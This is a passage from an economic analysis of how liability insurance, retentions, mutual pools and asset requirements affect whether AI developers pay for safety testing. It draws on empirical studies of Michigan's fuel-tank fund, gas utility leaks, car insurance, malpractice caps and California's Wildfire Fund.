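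How much an insurance policy weakens care depends on how much of the insured's own money it replaces. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) describes a person with $200,000 who faces a $1 million liability and holds $500,000 of cover. An accident would bankrupt that person with or without the policy, so the policy weakens the incentive to take care only through its premium. If the premium is $30,000, the person has $170,000 left to lose instead of $200,000. Likewise, if the $600 million developer buys $300 million of cover for about $3 million, it still loses everything in a $1 billion accident, so it still tests. It stops testing only when the cover passes $500 million. Up to that point, the insurance mostly pays victims money they would not otherwise have received.

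A large retention can preserve this incentive under a full mandate. If the $600 million developer must bear the first $550 million of any loss and an insurer pays the remaining $450 million, testing saves the developer $5.5 million even if the premium is flat. *Mandatory insurance and the judgment-proof problem* (Polborn, 1998) seems to follow the same logic. According to Feess and Hege, Polborn found that compulsory cover barely reduces care if the policy has the largest retention the injurer can bear and the injurer is wealthy enough to pay the premium in advance. Faure observes that lawmakers often forbid retentions in compulsory policies because they want victims to collect in full. A law could preserve the incentive and still compensate victims in full by having the insurer pay them first and then collect the retention from the firm.

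Another remedy is inspection. As Feess and Hege describe a 1996 model by Jost, compulsory insurance works if insurers can audit firms and the regulator approves only contracts that induce proper care. In Feess and Hege's own model, the firm chooses whether to pay for monitoring. Proving that it tests would save a fully insured developer $5 million a year, so it would buy any reliable audit that costs less than that.

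Feess and Hege conclude that cover for the full harm is better than partial cover whenever firms prefer to be monitored. A related paper, *Safety monitoring, capital structure, and "financial responsibility"*, finds that full cover from an insurer or lender can always achieve the best available result. Earlier models supported holding lenders liable for only part of the harm, and the paper attributes the difference to how it models monitoring. So the argument for requiring full cover depends on whether an outsider can check the firm's care at a reasonable cost. For AI, the outsider would need to know which tests reduce the risk, as well as whether the developer ran them.

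Faure adds several practical conditions. A mandate fails if insurers refuse to offer coverage, which he says seems to have happened under Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990. American insurers and other firms, however, developed new products to meet a similar requirement for oil pollution. Insurers with little competition have less reason to fit premiums to each firm's behavior. Forcing insurers to accept every applicant would stop them from turning down dangerous firms, but allowing them to refuse applicants in effect lets them decide who may operate.

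An insurer that must pay victims under a compulsory policy, even when the firm broke the policy's terms, may have a right to recover the money from the firm. It can recover no more than the firm owns. An insurer charging a flat premium would have to succeed against the $400 million developer in more than 63 percent of cases of carelessness to make testing worthwhile.

The state could instead require firms to have a minimum level of assets before they operate. In the running example, requiring just over $500 million would make every remaining developer test, without insurers having to observe anything. But it would also exclude smaller developers whose products are worth more than the harm they cause. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but that either can be better when they can't. An insurance mandate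 excludes fewer firms because a developer needs only enough money for the premium, not the whole loss. He notes that companies may be able to borrow against future profits to pay the premium.

### A pool of five firms

Five developers, each facing the risk in the running example and each able to pay its share, could agree to split every loss equally. If one of them tests, the pool's expected losses fall by $10 million, but the tester saves only $2 million of that. Testing costs it $5 million, so it stops. The others do the same, and each pays $20 million a year instead of the $15 million it would have paid if all five had tested.

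A retention can fix this. Suppose the developer that causes an accident pays the first R million dollars alone, and all five split the rest equally. The accident then costs that developer R + (1,000 − R)/5 million dollars. The developer tests when this cost exceeds $500 million, which requires a retention above $375 million, or a higher one if the pool has more members.

| Firms in the pool | What testing saves a member with no retention | Retention above which a member tests |
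|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.3m | $250m |
| 5 | $2m | $375m |
| 10 | $1m | $444m |
| 50 | $0.2m | $490m |

The economist Bengt Holmström studied the general problem in a 1982 paper on teams. He showed that if nobody can observe each member's effort, and the members split their entire joint result, no split gives all of them the right incentive. One solution is to penalize everyone for a bad result. In the pool, each member would pay $1 billion after any accident, so each would save $10 million by testing. But the pool would collect $5 billion for a $1 billion loss. An outsider would have to keep the other $4 billion, because if the members shared it, each would again pay only $200 million on net.

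Unlike Holmström's teams, a liability pool usually knows whose product caused the accident, so it can charge that member more. Without a retention, the member already pays $200 million of its own loss, so it must expect to pay the other four more than $300 million extra afterward. Over ten years that is $30 million a year, ignoring interest. Expulsion after an accident has the same effect if membership is worth more than $300 million to the firm.

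A pool that monitors its members can use much smaller penalties, because it doesn't have to wait for a rare accident. A member gains $3 million a year by skipping the testing, so a surcharge above $3 million is enough to deter it if the pool always notices, and one above $15 million is enough if the pool notices one time in five. Members have good reason to pay for inspections, since each untested rival adds $2 million to everyone else's expected costs. Expulsion is more dangerous if the law requires membership to do business, since competitors could use it to remove a rival.

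Pools work less well for poor firms. Five developers with $400 million each could together pay a $1 billion loss, which would be better for the victims. But testing would save each developer only $2 million in the pool, compared with $4 million on its own. A retention can't make up the difference, because each can still lose at most $400 million. If one flaw causes an accident at all five developers in the same week, each owes as much in the pool as it would have owed alone.

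### When nobody knows the risk

A solvent developer that underestimates the risk may also skip the testing, even though it is fully liable and recovers nothing. If it believes an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is, it expects testing to save it only $1 million.

Uncertainty alone doesn't have this effect. Suppose the developer thinks testing is equally likely to cut the risk by 1 percentage point or by 0.1. The average cut, 0.55 points, is worth $5.5 million, so a developer that goes by averages still tests. But it takes too little care if its guesses are too low on average, and a developer eager to release a product can easily choose a low guess when nobody can prove it wrong.

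An insurer that estimates the risk more accurately can correct for a developer's underestimate. If testing lowers the premium by $10 million, the developer will test, even if it believes the risk is small. Faure accepts this as an argument for compulsory insurance when injurers greatly underestimate the harm they may cause, though he would first try giving them better information. A developer that underestimates the risk would not voluntarily pay $10 million for cover it considers worth $1 million.

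Insurers often can't estimate the risk precisely. Suppose an insurer knows only that an untested developer has between a 0.5 and 6 percent chance each year of an accident that would lead to $1 billion in claims. Expected claims are then between $5 million and $60 million a year. If the insurer charges $20 million, it may lose heavily. If it charges $60 million, developers that consider themselves safe will stay away and the dangerous ones will buy. Insuring more developers doesn't solve the problem, because an insurer that has misjudged one of them has probably misjudged them all in the same direction. The insurer also needs enough capital to survive being wrong, and its investors expect a return on that capital. It may therefore reasonably add a large margin to the premium or refuse to offer coverage.

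A large margin need not weaken care, as long as testing still lowers the premium by $10 million. It mainly discourages firms from buying cover, or from releasing products if cover is compulsory. If the insurer refuses to offer cover and cover is optional, the developer again risks only its own assets, so it tests if it has $600 million but not if it has $400 million. If cover is compulsory, a refusal keeps the product off the market. Keeping a dangerous product off the market might be sensible, but the insurer may have refused only because it lacked data.

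Pooling requires less knowledge of the risk than insurance does. Skogh and Lindgren, whose work Feess and Hege summarize, argue that mutual funds can do better than insurance when nobody can estimate reliable probabilities, because members can pay after a loss instead of agreeing on a premium beforehand. The five developers need only believe that they are about equally dangerous. But if they can't tell what makes one developer safer than another, they can't charge safer developers less, and the incentive to test falls to $2 million each.

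### Losses that destroy the payers

Insurers can be judgment-proof too. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and the developer has $10 billion in assets and buys $20 billion of cover above that, about the most Trout thinks any single company has ever assembled. Cutting the annual chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion a year to society, but only $300 million to the developer, even if its premium tracks the risk exactly. To get that reduction, the developer would pay for $5 million of testing but would not accept a delay that cost it $500 million in revenue.

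A government can pay more than any insurer because it can tax. It could also charge the developer in advance for the risk, and a charge based on the whole $100 billion would restore the missing incentive if officials could estimate that risk. But if the accident wrecked the economy, the government would be trying to raise the money from the victims, and might have no tax base left.

An accident that killed everyone would leave no one to sue, hear the case or pay damages. Strict liability, unlimited damages and compulsory insurance would therefore add nothing to the developer's expected costs from such an event. An insurer would not expect to pay a claim for it, so competition would push that part of the premium toward zero, however likely the event was. The people who run the developer would also die, which gives them a strong reason to be careful regardless of liability.

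Any legal incentive has to take effect before a loss too large to pay or to estimate occurs. Shavell suggests direct safety regulation for firms that can't pay, but notes that a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may do too much of a risky activity. A fee that rises with the risk could address both problems, but the regulator would have to estimate a risk that insurers could not estimate.

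Ordinary liability can still help if the same precautions prevent smaller accidents. Suppose testing costs $5 million a year and, besides making a catastrophe less likely, cuts the yearly chance of a $60 million accident from 20 percent to 10 percent. The developer can easily pay damages of that size, so testing saves it an expected $6 million a year, and it would test even if it ignored the catastrophe. If it could recover more than a sixth of those damages, testing would save it less than $5 million a year, and it would stop.

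## What happened when insurance, indemnity or caps changed

When a new law shifts the cost of accidents for one group of firms but not for similar firms elsewhere, economists can compare the two groups to estimate how much the shift changed their behavior. They call this a natural experiment. None of the experiments described here involved AI developers. The one most directly relevant to recovering liability costs involved gas stations.

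### Michigan closes its fund for leaking fuel tanks

Before 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks at gas stations were single-walled bare steel, which corrodes and eventually lets fuel leak into the groundwater. In 1988 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered tank owners to prove they could pay for cleanups and third-party damage, with at least $1 million of coverage per leak. Many owners were judgment-proof, because a bad leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn.

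Station owners protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states created public funds to pay instead. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied the neighboring states of Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. An owner typically paid a flat premium of $100 per tank a year, far below the cost of the coverage, whatever the tank's age, material or history of leaks. A fuel tax of about one cent a gallon supplied most of the money.

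Some funds could refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, but an EPA official told Yin and colleagues that administrators did not necessarily do so. Owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and a refusal would have left the pollution in the ground. A fund created to clean up pollution is therefore unlikely to refuse careless owners often enough to deter them.

By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund open. Michigan would have needed another $234 million to do the same, and there was public opposition to higher fuel taxes, so it closed its fund to new claims. From July 1, 1995, tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Indiana had set its tax high enough from the start, and its fund continued without major changes.

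Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, the insurer Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 percent to the price. Yin and colleagues also collected 1997 prices from three insurers for a typical station with three tanks. A new fiberglass system cost between $825 and $1,350 a year to insure. For unprotected steel tanks from 1975, one insurer refused cover and the other two charged $3,800 and $5,610.

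These differences were large enough to pay for precautions. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early cost the owner about $2,700, because the money was spent sooner, but saved about $3,300 in premiums. Under the state fund, neither choice would have reduced the owner's fees.

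| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from mid-1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until December 1998 to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference amounted to about 400 fewer leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years. Avoiding those leaks saved Michigan roughly $400 million in cleanup costs, at an average of $125,000 per leak.

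About half of the extra fall came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate dropped from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The number of tanks per station fell by 16 percent in Michigan and hardly changed in Illinois. The number of tanks over 20 years old at these stations did not rise in Michigan but rose by 31 percent in Illinois. Nobody recorded how well owners maintained their equipment, so the evidence for greater care comes from the changes in tanks and leak rates.

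The other half came from closures. The share of stations still active fell by about the same amount in Michigan and Illinois (56 and 57 percentage points), but the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more often. While open, they had averaged 18 leaks per 100 stations a year, compared with 10 in Illinois. Risk-based premiums therefore seem to have affected activity as well as care, by leading the most dangerous stations to close.

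### What else could explain the fall

Studies of insurance often can't show whether cover makes people careless or careless people buy more cover. Yin and colleagues mention a study in which Kansas banks that belonged to the state's deposit insurance system failed more often than those that didn't, which is consistent with both explanations. Evidence from the tank funds avoids this problem because the funds were so cheap that practically every owner joined, and Michigan then moved all its owners to private insurance at once. The state was not reacting to a falling leak rate either, since a 1995 report had predicted more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998.

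A more serious worry is that Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 without any change in insurance. That leaves an extra fall of about 0.95, which is 15 percent of the starting rate and about 2,000 leaks over eight years. The same calculation with Indiana gives about 12 percent. The headline figure of more than 20 percent therefore assumes that the three states' rates would otherwise have fallen by the same absolute amount rather than the same percentage. Catching up is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Michigan's rate was above Illinois's every year through 1995 and below it in most later years, and a state that was only catching up would not be expected to overtake.

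Owners with private insurance also had more reason to hide a leak, because reporting it raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues can't rule out that owners hid leaks, but they doubt it happened much. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day and could lose coverage altogether. Inspectors in both Michigan and Illinois visited 30 to 40 percent of facilities each year. Buyers usually tested the soil before purchasing a station, and regulators required a test whenever an owner removed a tank.

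The federal deadline also complicates the comparison. The number of active stations dropped abruptly in Illinois in 1999, just after the deadline, but not in Michigan, where most outdated stations had already closed or upgraded. Private insurance may therefore have brought forward some improvements that the law would soon have required.

Only one state, Michigan, changed its system, and something else may have happened there at about the same time. The study's margins of error don't account for that possibility, because they reflect mistakes in recording leaks. Yin and colleagues ask other researchers to repeat the analysis in the nine states that closed their funds later.

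Even if the switch caused the whole difference, Michigan changed several things at once. Premiums began to vary with risk, but owners also lost a large subsidy, and insurers could now refuse to cover them. The study can't separate these effects. It also doesn't compare insured owners with owners who had to pay for leaks themselves, since Michigan's owners were covered both before and after 1995. It is good evidence that recovery priced by risk leads to fewer accidents than recovery at a low flat fee, but it can't show whether either is better or worse than no recovery.

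### Gas utilities that charge customers for leaked gas

*Price Regulation and Environmental Externalities* (Hausman and Muehlenbachs, 2019) examines the American utilities that pipe natural gas to homes and businesses. State commissions set these utilities' prices, and most let them charge customers for gas that leaks on the way, much as Michigan's owners recovered their losses from a fund. This practice goes back to a 1935 Supreme Court decision that treated some loss as unavoidable even in a carefully run company. In a 2013 survey, 19 of 41 commissions said they gave utilities no incentive to manage lost gas.

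Utilities can usually recover the cost of repairs as well. A utility would then be indifferent between fixing a leak and ignoring it, like the modeled firm that gets back all its losses and all its spending on care. Hausman and Muehlenbachs point out that the utility will make too few repairs if they take any management effort that nobody reimburses.

To find out what utilities were willing to spend, the study used a change in federal safety rules that took effect in 2010. The rules required each utility to assess and reduce the risks in its own network, so they put the most pressure on utilities with the leakiest pipes. Those utilities cut their leaks the most. For every extra thousand cubic feet per mile that a utility had been losing before 2010, it cut its losses afterward by an extra 430 cubic feet per mile. Hausman and Muehlenbachs then compared the reduction in leaks with the increase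 in operating costs.

Utilities spent an estimated $0.48 for each thousand cubic feet of gas they stopped losing, and that gas was worth $5.67. The estimate is imprecise. The true cost could be zero, but it was clearly below $5.67. A company that paid for its own lost gas would already have made repairs that saved more than ten times their cost. These utilities apparently left them undone until the safety rules tightened. Counting the climate damage from leaked gas, each thousand cubic feet saved was worth at least $30 to society.

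Replacing old pipes shows the opposite pattern. Hausman and Muehlenbachs estimate that it costs $103 per thousand cubic feet of gas saved, or $48 to $211 under different assumptions. A utility earns a regulated return on money it invests in new pipes, but not on money it spends on repairs. This fits the prediction that a firm will overspend on the kinds of care that a payer reimburses most generously, but it doesn't prove it. New pipes also prevent explosions in crowded neighborhoods, and commissions may have approved them for that reason.

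All the utilities in the study had regulated prices, so Hausman and Muehlenbachs had no unregulated group for comparison and used a hypothetical company that minimizes its costs instead. That standard is demanding, since companies in ordinary markets may also overlook cheap ways to save energy. The study also measures leaks imprecisely. It counts lost gas as the difference between what a utility buys and sells, and about 30 percent of the original observations are negative, which is impossible for a real leak. The statistical method is meant to handle such errors but can't remove the uncertainty they cause.

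Lost gas also differs from third-party liability because it is property the utility has already bought, so the utility knows what the loss costs without waiting for a court to award damages. If reimbursement can make a company ignore a loss this visible, there is little reason to expect a company to be more careful about a reimbursed liability that might arise years later. However, a lawsuit brings publicity that a slow leak does not, and a company may want to avoid that.

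Hausman and Muehlenbachs suggest that commissions reimburse every utility at the national average leak rate. A utility that leaked less than average would keep the savings, and one that leaked more would bear the extra cost. This would make loss reimbursement much more like price pass-through. Because some utilities inherited worse pipes than others, the benchmark could instead be the average for similar companies. Either version would need better leak measurements than most utilities have now.

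### Drivers with more insurance

Car insurance offers far more accidents to study than most commercial liability insurance does. Weisburd (2015), in *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts*, used an Israeli insurer's records from 2001 to 2008. Employers chose the cover for some drivers, which reduced what an accident cost those drivers by an average of $235. Each $100 reduction raised the probability of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, or about 10 percent of the average accident rate of 16.3 percent. If the effect is proportional, the full $235 reduction would add about 4 percentage points.

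Employers chose the insurance, so this design avoids the problem of risky drivers choosing more of it. It works only if employers' choices were unrelated to how, where and how much their employees drove. The insurer's records also include only reported accidents. Drivers who pay less after an accident may be more willing to report a dent, which would look like worse driving.

Traffic deaths are much harder to hide. *On the road again* followed American states from 1982 to 2006 as they changed the minimum liability insurance drivers had to carry. A 10 percent increase in the average minimum went with an increase of about 1 percent in the traffic fatality rate. The study describes this effect as relatively small, but higher minimums as still a questionable trade given the value of the lives lost. States choose when to raise their minimums, so other changes at the same time could explain some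 of the increase in deaths.

Cohen and Dehejia (2004) examined states that made car insurance compulsory and also found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths. Deaths rose too in states that adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause. The same timing problem applies, since a state may change its insurance laws in response to what is happening on its roads.

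These results are striking because drivers, as Parsons noted, have a reason to be careful that manufacturers lack. But a driver saves effort every day by being slightly less attentive, while a company may have to deliberately cancel a safety test. The percentages from car insurance therefore can't be used as either an upper or a lower bound for companies.

### Firms that could walk away from the bill

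The fuel tank rules also addressed owners who could not afford to pay for a leak. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) compares compulsory insurance with fines after a leak and with rules on how to manage a tank. Fines do little to deter a small firm that can declare bankruptcy. Management rules don't work well either, because regulators lack the staff to monitor every firm. They can much more easily check that a firm has insurance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther find that insurance reduced toxic releases from underground tanks.

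Boomhower (2019) studied a similar requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. Producers can leave behind polluted land and unplugged wells, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays to clean them up. Texas began to require producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee the state can draw on if the company doesn't meet its obligations. Some small producers left the industry, and those that left tended to have worse environmental records. The small producers that remained reduced their output, large ones changed little, and environmental outcomes improved.

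The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this pattern. But the improvement came partly from companies leaving, so it doesn't measure how much more careful any given company became. A comparison over time could also reflect changes in oil prices or in how strictly the state enforced its other rules.

Akey and Appel (2021) studied a change in the opposite direction. In 1998, the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder in some parts of the country to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Courts elsewhere already gave parents similar protection, so those parents' subsidiaries served as a comparison group. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions, apparently by investing less in pollution control rather than by producing more. Companies report these emissions to the government themselves, so part of the increase could reflect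 a change in reporting, because a parent with less to fear from liability has less reason to understate its subsidiary's emissions.

The companies in these studies avoid paying liability costs rather than recovering them afterwards, so neither study is directly about recovery. But both suggest that firms notice the difference between a liability they will have to pay and one they can leave to somebody else. For a small AI developer, the closest equivalent would be a requirement to post a bond. For a large technology company that develops AI through a subsidiary, the more relevant question is whether victims could collect from the parent company.

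### Caps on malpractice damages

Many American states limit the damages that patients can win from doctors and hospitals. These caps usually apply only to noneconomic damages, such as compensation for pain, and not to medical bills or lost wages. Zabinski and Black (2022) compared hospitals in five states that adopted caps in the mid-2000s with hospitals in other states. Many kinds of preventable harm to patients became more common after the caps, as one would expect if lower damages made hospitals less careful.

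Frakes and Jena (2016) found weaker effects, with no clear decline in the quality of treatment after states capped noneconomic damages. But treatment seemed to improve where the law began to expect a higher standard of care from doctors. This suggests that the standard of care a court requires may matter more than how much the defendant pays, at least for doctors, who are judged under negligence.

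The two studies cover different periods and use different hospital records, which may explain part of their disagreement. Both rely on records that hospitals compile mainly for other purposes, and a hospital that improves its record-keeping can appear to be getting more dangerous. States also often adopt caps during a crisis in malpractice insurance, when much else is changing.

A cap may also have little effect on individual doctors because, as Danzon observed, they typically carry almost complete liability cover. The cap therefore mostly reduces what their insurers pay. If a doctor's premium depends little on the quality of care, the cap takes away an incentive that was already weak. Finding little change after a cap may therefore reflect doctors' existing insurance. A developer that pays its own damages could respond more strongly to a cap.

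### Liability rules in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe care directly instead of inferring it from accidents. Angelova et al. (2014) asked participants to act as firms that could spend money to reduce the chance of harming a third party, under strict liability, negligence or no liability. Participants spent more on safety under either liability rule than under none, and the two rules worked about equally well.

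Whether participants could pay for the whole harm made no clear difference to how much they invested. This doesn't fit well with the prediction that firms with too few assets take less care, or with what happened in Texas. People in a laboratory may respond to the idea of being liable as well as to the sum at stake, or the experiment may not have given them enough reason to exploit their limited means. A company with accountants and lawyers, deciding about millions of dollars over many years, is more likely to notice that bankruptcy limits its losses.

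The experimenter also sets the probability of an accident and tells everyone what it is. This removes the biggest obstacle researchers face when they study real firms, but also the uncertainty that makes AI liability hard to price. Laboratory results are therefore most useful for testing whether people respond at all to a rule they understand.

### The results by type of recovery

| What changed | Study | What followed | Main reason for doubt |
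|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based private insurance replaced a flat-fee public fund | Yin and colleagues | Leaks fell by 1.53 per 100 facilities a year more than in Illinois | Michigan began with more leaks, and only one state switched |
| Safety rules tightened for utilities that charge customers for lost gas | Hausman and Muehlenbachs | Utilities spent $0.48 to save gas worth $5.67 | No unregulated companies for comparison, and poor leak data |
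| Employers chose drivers' insurance | Weisburd | Each $100 off the driver's accident costs added 1.7 points to the accident rate | Drivers may differ in how much they drive or report |
| States raised compulsory liability cover for drivers | *On the road again* | A 1% higher minimum went with 0.1% more deaths | States choose when to change the minimum |
| States made car insurance compulsory | Cohen and Dehejia | Traffic deaths rose | States may have been reacting to road conditions |
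| Texas required bonds from oil and gas producers | Boomhower | Environmental outcomes improved and some small firms left | Hard to separate greater care from the departure of bad firms |
| Parent companies gained protection from subsidiaries' cleanup costs | Akey and Appel | Subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose | Companies report their own emissions |
| States capped noneconomic malpractice damages | Zabinski and Black | Many kinds of preventable harm became more common | Hospital records may change along with care |
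| States capped noneconomic malpractice damages | Frakes and Jena | No clear decline in quality | Doctors' insurance may already have weakened their incentives |

In most of these studies, people and firms took less care, or did more of a risky activity, when someone else bore more of the cost. The exceptions are that Frakes and Jena found no effect from caps, and laboratory work found no effect from limited means. The effect sizes can't be averaged because the studies measure different things and involve different changes in cost.

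The tank study is the only one in the table that compares two ways of pricing the same kind of recovery, so it is the best evidence there that the design of the cover matters as well as the amount. Weisburd's result is consistent with the Michigan result. Drivers became less careful when cover reduced what they paid after an accident, whereas tank owners became more careful because better equipment lowered their premiums.

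### Why fuel leaks are a weak guide to catastrophes

Michigan had about 26,000 facilities, counting closed ones, in the eight years after its fund ended. At 2.56 leaks per 100 facilities a year, they would have had more than 5,000 leaks, enough to detect even a modest change. Now suppose there are five AI developers, each with a 2 percent chance a year of causing a disaster, which careful testing would cut to 1 percent. The chance of no disaster over eight years is 45 percent if nobody tests and 67 percent if everyone does. Eight years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the developers were testing.

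Insurers of AI developers face the same shortage of evidence. Tank insurers could charge more for old steel tanks because engineers knew why tanks leaked and which ones leaked most. One study of several hundred facilities in California found that more than 75 percent of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old, and an insurer could learn a tank's age and material from a form. Nobody has a comparable record showing which features of an AI model predict a catastrophe, so an insurer could not copy the Michigan premiums for AI.

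Premiums could reflect nearly all the expected harm from leaks because an average leak cost far less than the $1 million of cover that owners had to carry. They could not do so for a disaster that cost more than the policy limit.

A record of ordinary gas pipeline accidents can be misleading because it can leave out rare disasters. Accidents in American gas distribution kill an average of 11 people a year. A 1996 explosion in Puerto Rico killed 33, but the data Hausman and Muehlenbachs used don't cover Puerto Rico. A 1937 explosion at a Texas school killed around 300. Hausman and Muehlenbachs estimate that the safety benefits of preventing leaks are small compared with the climate benefits, but they warn that one such disaster could change the calculation.

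Reducing frequent accidents may not reduce rare ones. The danger of a gas explosion depends on how much gas escapes, where it collects and how many people are nearby. A utility could save a lot of gas by repairing equipment outside a city while leaving a small leak under a crowded street. An AI developer whose premium fell each year it had fewer minor incidents could make the same mistake, concentrating on the failures that produce claims and neglecting rare ones that have not happened yet.

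## California utilities that recover wildfire damages from customers

Power lines sometimes start fires that destroy whole towns. When this happens in California, the company that owns the line owes damages to thousands of people. No law caps what the courts can award, and the company may be able to recover the money from its customers. This is the closest real example of third-party liability that is both recoverable and effectively unlimited. Three investor-owned companies serve most Californians: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E). Each has an exclusive territory, and a state commission sets its prices.

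### Strict liability and a regulator that can refuse recovery

California's constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes or damages their property for public use. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, courts have extended this duty to unintended damage and then to private utilities. A utility whose equipment starts a fire must therefore pay for all the property damage, however careful it was. If it was negligent, it must also pay for harms such as pain and suffering. The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets the companies' prices, notes in *Senate Bill 254 Information and Recommendations* (2026) that in every other Western state, private utilities are liable for a fire only if they were at least negligent.

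The doctrine is based on the idea that everyone who benefits from a public project should share its costs. In a 1999 case against Edison, a court reasoned that a utility resembles a government because it can recover damages from its customers. In that case, a short circuit damaged about $150,000 of communications equipment after a large bird sat on a power line.

Before allowing recovery, the commission reviews whether a utility managed its equipment prudently, and in 2017 it refused to let SDG&E charge customers $379 million for fires in 2007. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Public utilities* (2019), those fires cost SDG&E $2.4 billion, most of which it recovered from insurers and other companies. Shareholders had already paid about $40 million, so the refusal raised their share to roughly 17 percent of the total. It also showed credit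 rating agencies that a utility could be strictly liable to victims and still be unable to recover the cost, and it contributed to downgrades at all three companies.

In 2018 a metal hook on a PG&E transmission line broke, and the falling line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 structures. PG&E, then on criminal probation for a gas pipeline explosion, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and estimated its wildfire claims at $30 billion. From then on, the realistic alternative to recovering damages from customers was a bankrupt utility whose victims had to seek payment alongside its other creditors, rather than a utility that paid for everything itself.

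### How the 2019 law divides the cost of a fire

In July 2019, California passed Assembly Bill 1054, which created the Wildfire Fund. A utility's insurance covers the first $1 billion of claims each year, and the fund reimburses the utility for claims above that.

Shareholders and customers each contribute $10.5 billion to the fund. Shareholders pay $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year for ten years. Customers pay through a charge that the state first added to bills after its energy crisis of 2000–01. The California Public Utilities Commission's proposed *Decision Adopting Timing and Amount of 2026 Wildfire Fund Non-Bypassable Charge* (2025) would set the charge at $0.00591 per kilowatt-hour, or about $3 a month for a household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours.

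The Senate committee expected PG&E to pay 64.2 percent of the shareholders' contributions, Edison 31.5 percent and SDG&E 4.3 percent. The formula counts each company's land and power lines in areas of high fire risk, with an adjustment for past safety investments. But the law gave the state's finance director five days to set each company's share and provided for a revision only if another large utility joined (California Legislature, 2019). Making a line safer after the shares were set did not lower a company's contribution, much as installing a better tank did not lower a Michigan station owner's fee.

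Once a utility has paid substantially all the claims, it must ask the commission to review its conduct. The commission decides whether the utility acted in good faith and as a reasonable utility would have, given what it knew at the time. A range of reasonable practices can meet this standard, not only the best one. The commission can also divide the costs between shareholders and customers to account for wind, heat and humidity. The utility is therefore strictly liable to victims, but its shareholders bear the costs under something closer to a negligence rule.

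A utility normally has to prove that it acted reasonably. If it holds a safety certificate, the commission must presume that it did, unless another party raises "serious doubt" about its conduct, which the utility must then dispel. To get a certificate, a utility needs an approved wildfire plan, a board safety committee, an approved executive pay structure and a commitment to act on an outside assessment of its safety culture. All three companies have held certificates continuously since July 2019. Before the law passed, lawyers for ratepayers warned that shifting the burden of proof would make it hard to keep unreasonable costs off customers' bills.

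If the commission finds a utility imprudent, its shareholders must repay the fund, but only up to 20 percent of the equity invested in its transmission and distribution network. The limit covers three calendar years, so a company that had already reached it would owe nothing more for another fire caused by its imprudence in that period. The Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026) puts the current limits at $5.1 billion for PG&E, $4.3 billion for Edison and $1.5 billion for SDG&E. The limit does not apply if the company showed conscious or willful disregard for safety.

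If an Edison fire cost the fund $20 billion, the shareholders' repayment would depend on the commission's finding:

| Finding about Edison | Shareholders repay | Share of the $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent | Nothing | 0% |
| Imprudent | Up to $4.3 billion | About 22% |
| Conscious or willful disregard | Up to $20 billion | 100% |

In the middle row, Edison would bear only about a fifth of the loss, which weakens the conduct test as a deterrent. But $4.3 billion is close to a year's profit for Edison's parent company, so avoiding that loss could still justify a lot of ordinary maintenance.

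### Self-insurance with customers' money

The commission says the risk of catastrophic fires has left utilities effectively unable to buy liability insurance. PG&E and Edison now self-insure the first layer of claims, using reserves built up from customers' electricity bills. This is a form of recovery, unlike ordinary self-insurance, because customers pay for the utility's losses much as they would have through insurance premiums.

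Self-insurance can be cheaper for customers, since money left in the reserve after a year without a serious fire can help pay for later ones, and no insurer takes a profit. But no outside insurer has its own money at risk and therefore a reason to inspect the power lines. The utility's stake in this layer depends on how much of each claim its shareholders must pay. A 5 percent share of a $1 billion loss, for example, would cost them $50 million. With no share, they would lose nothing unless the commission later refused recovery.

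### The Eaton fire and the fund's extension

The fund faced only modest claims until 2025. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) lists liabilities of about $1.3 billion for PG&E's 2019 Kincade fire and about $2.15 billion for its 2021 Dixie fire. By July 2025, PG&E had received $404 million from the fund for the Dixie fire and expected $925 million in total.

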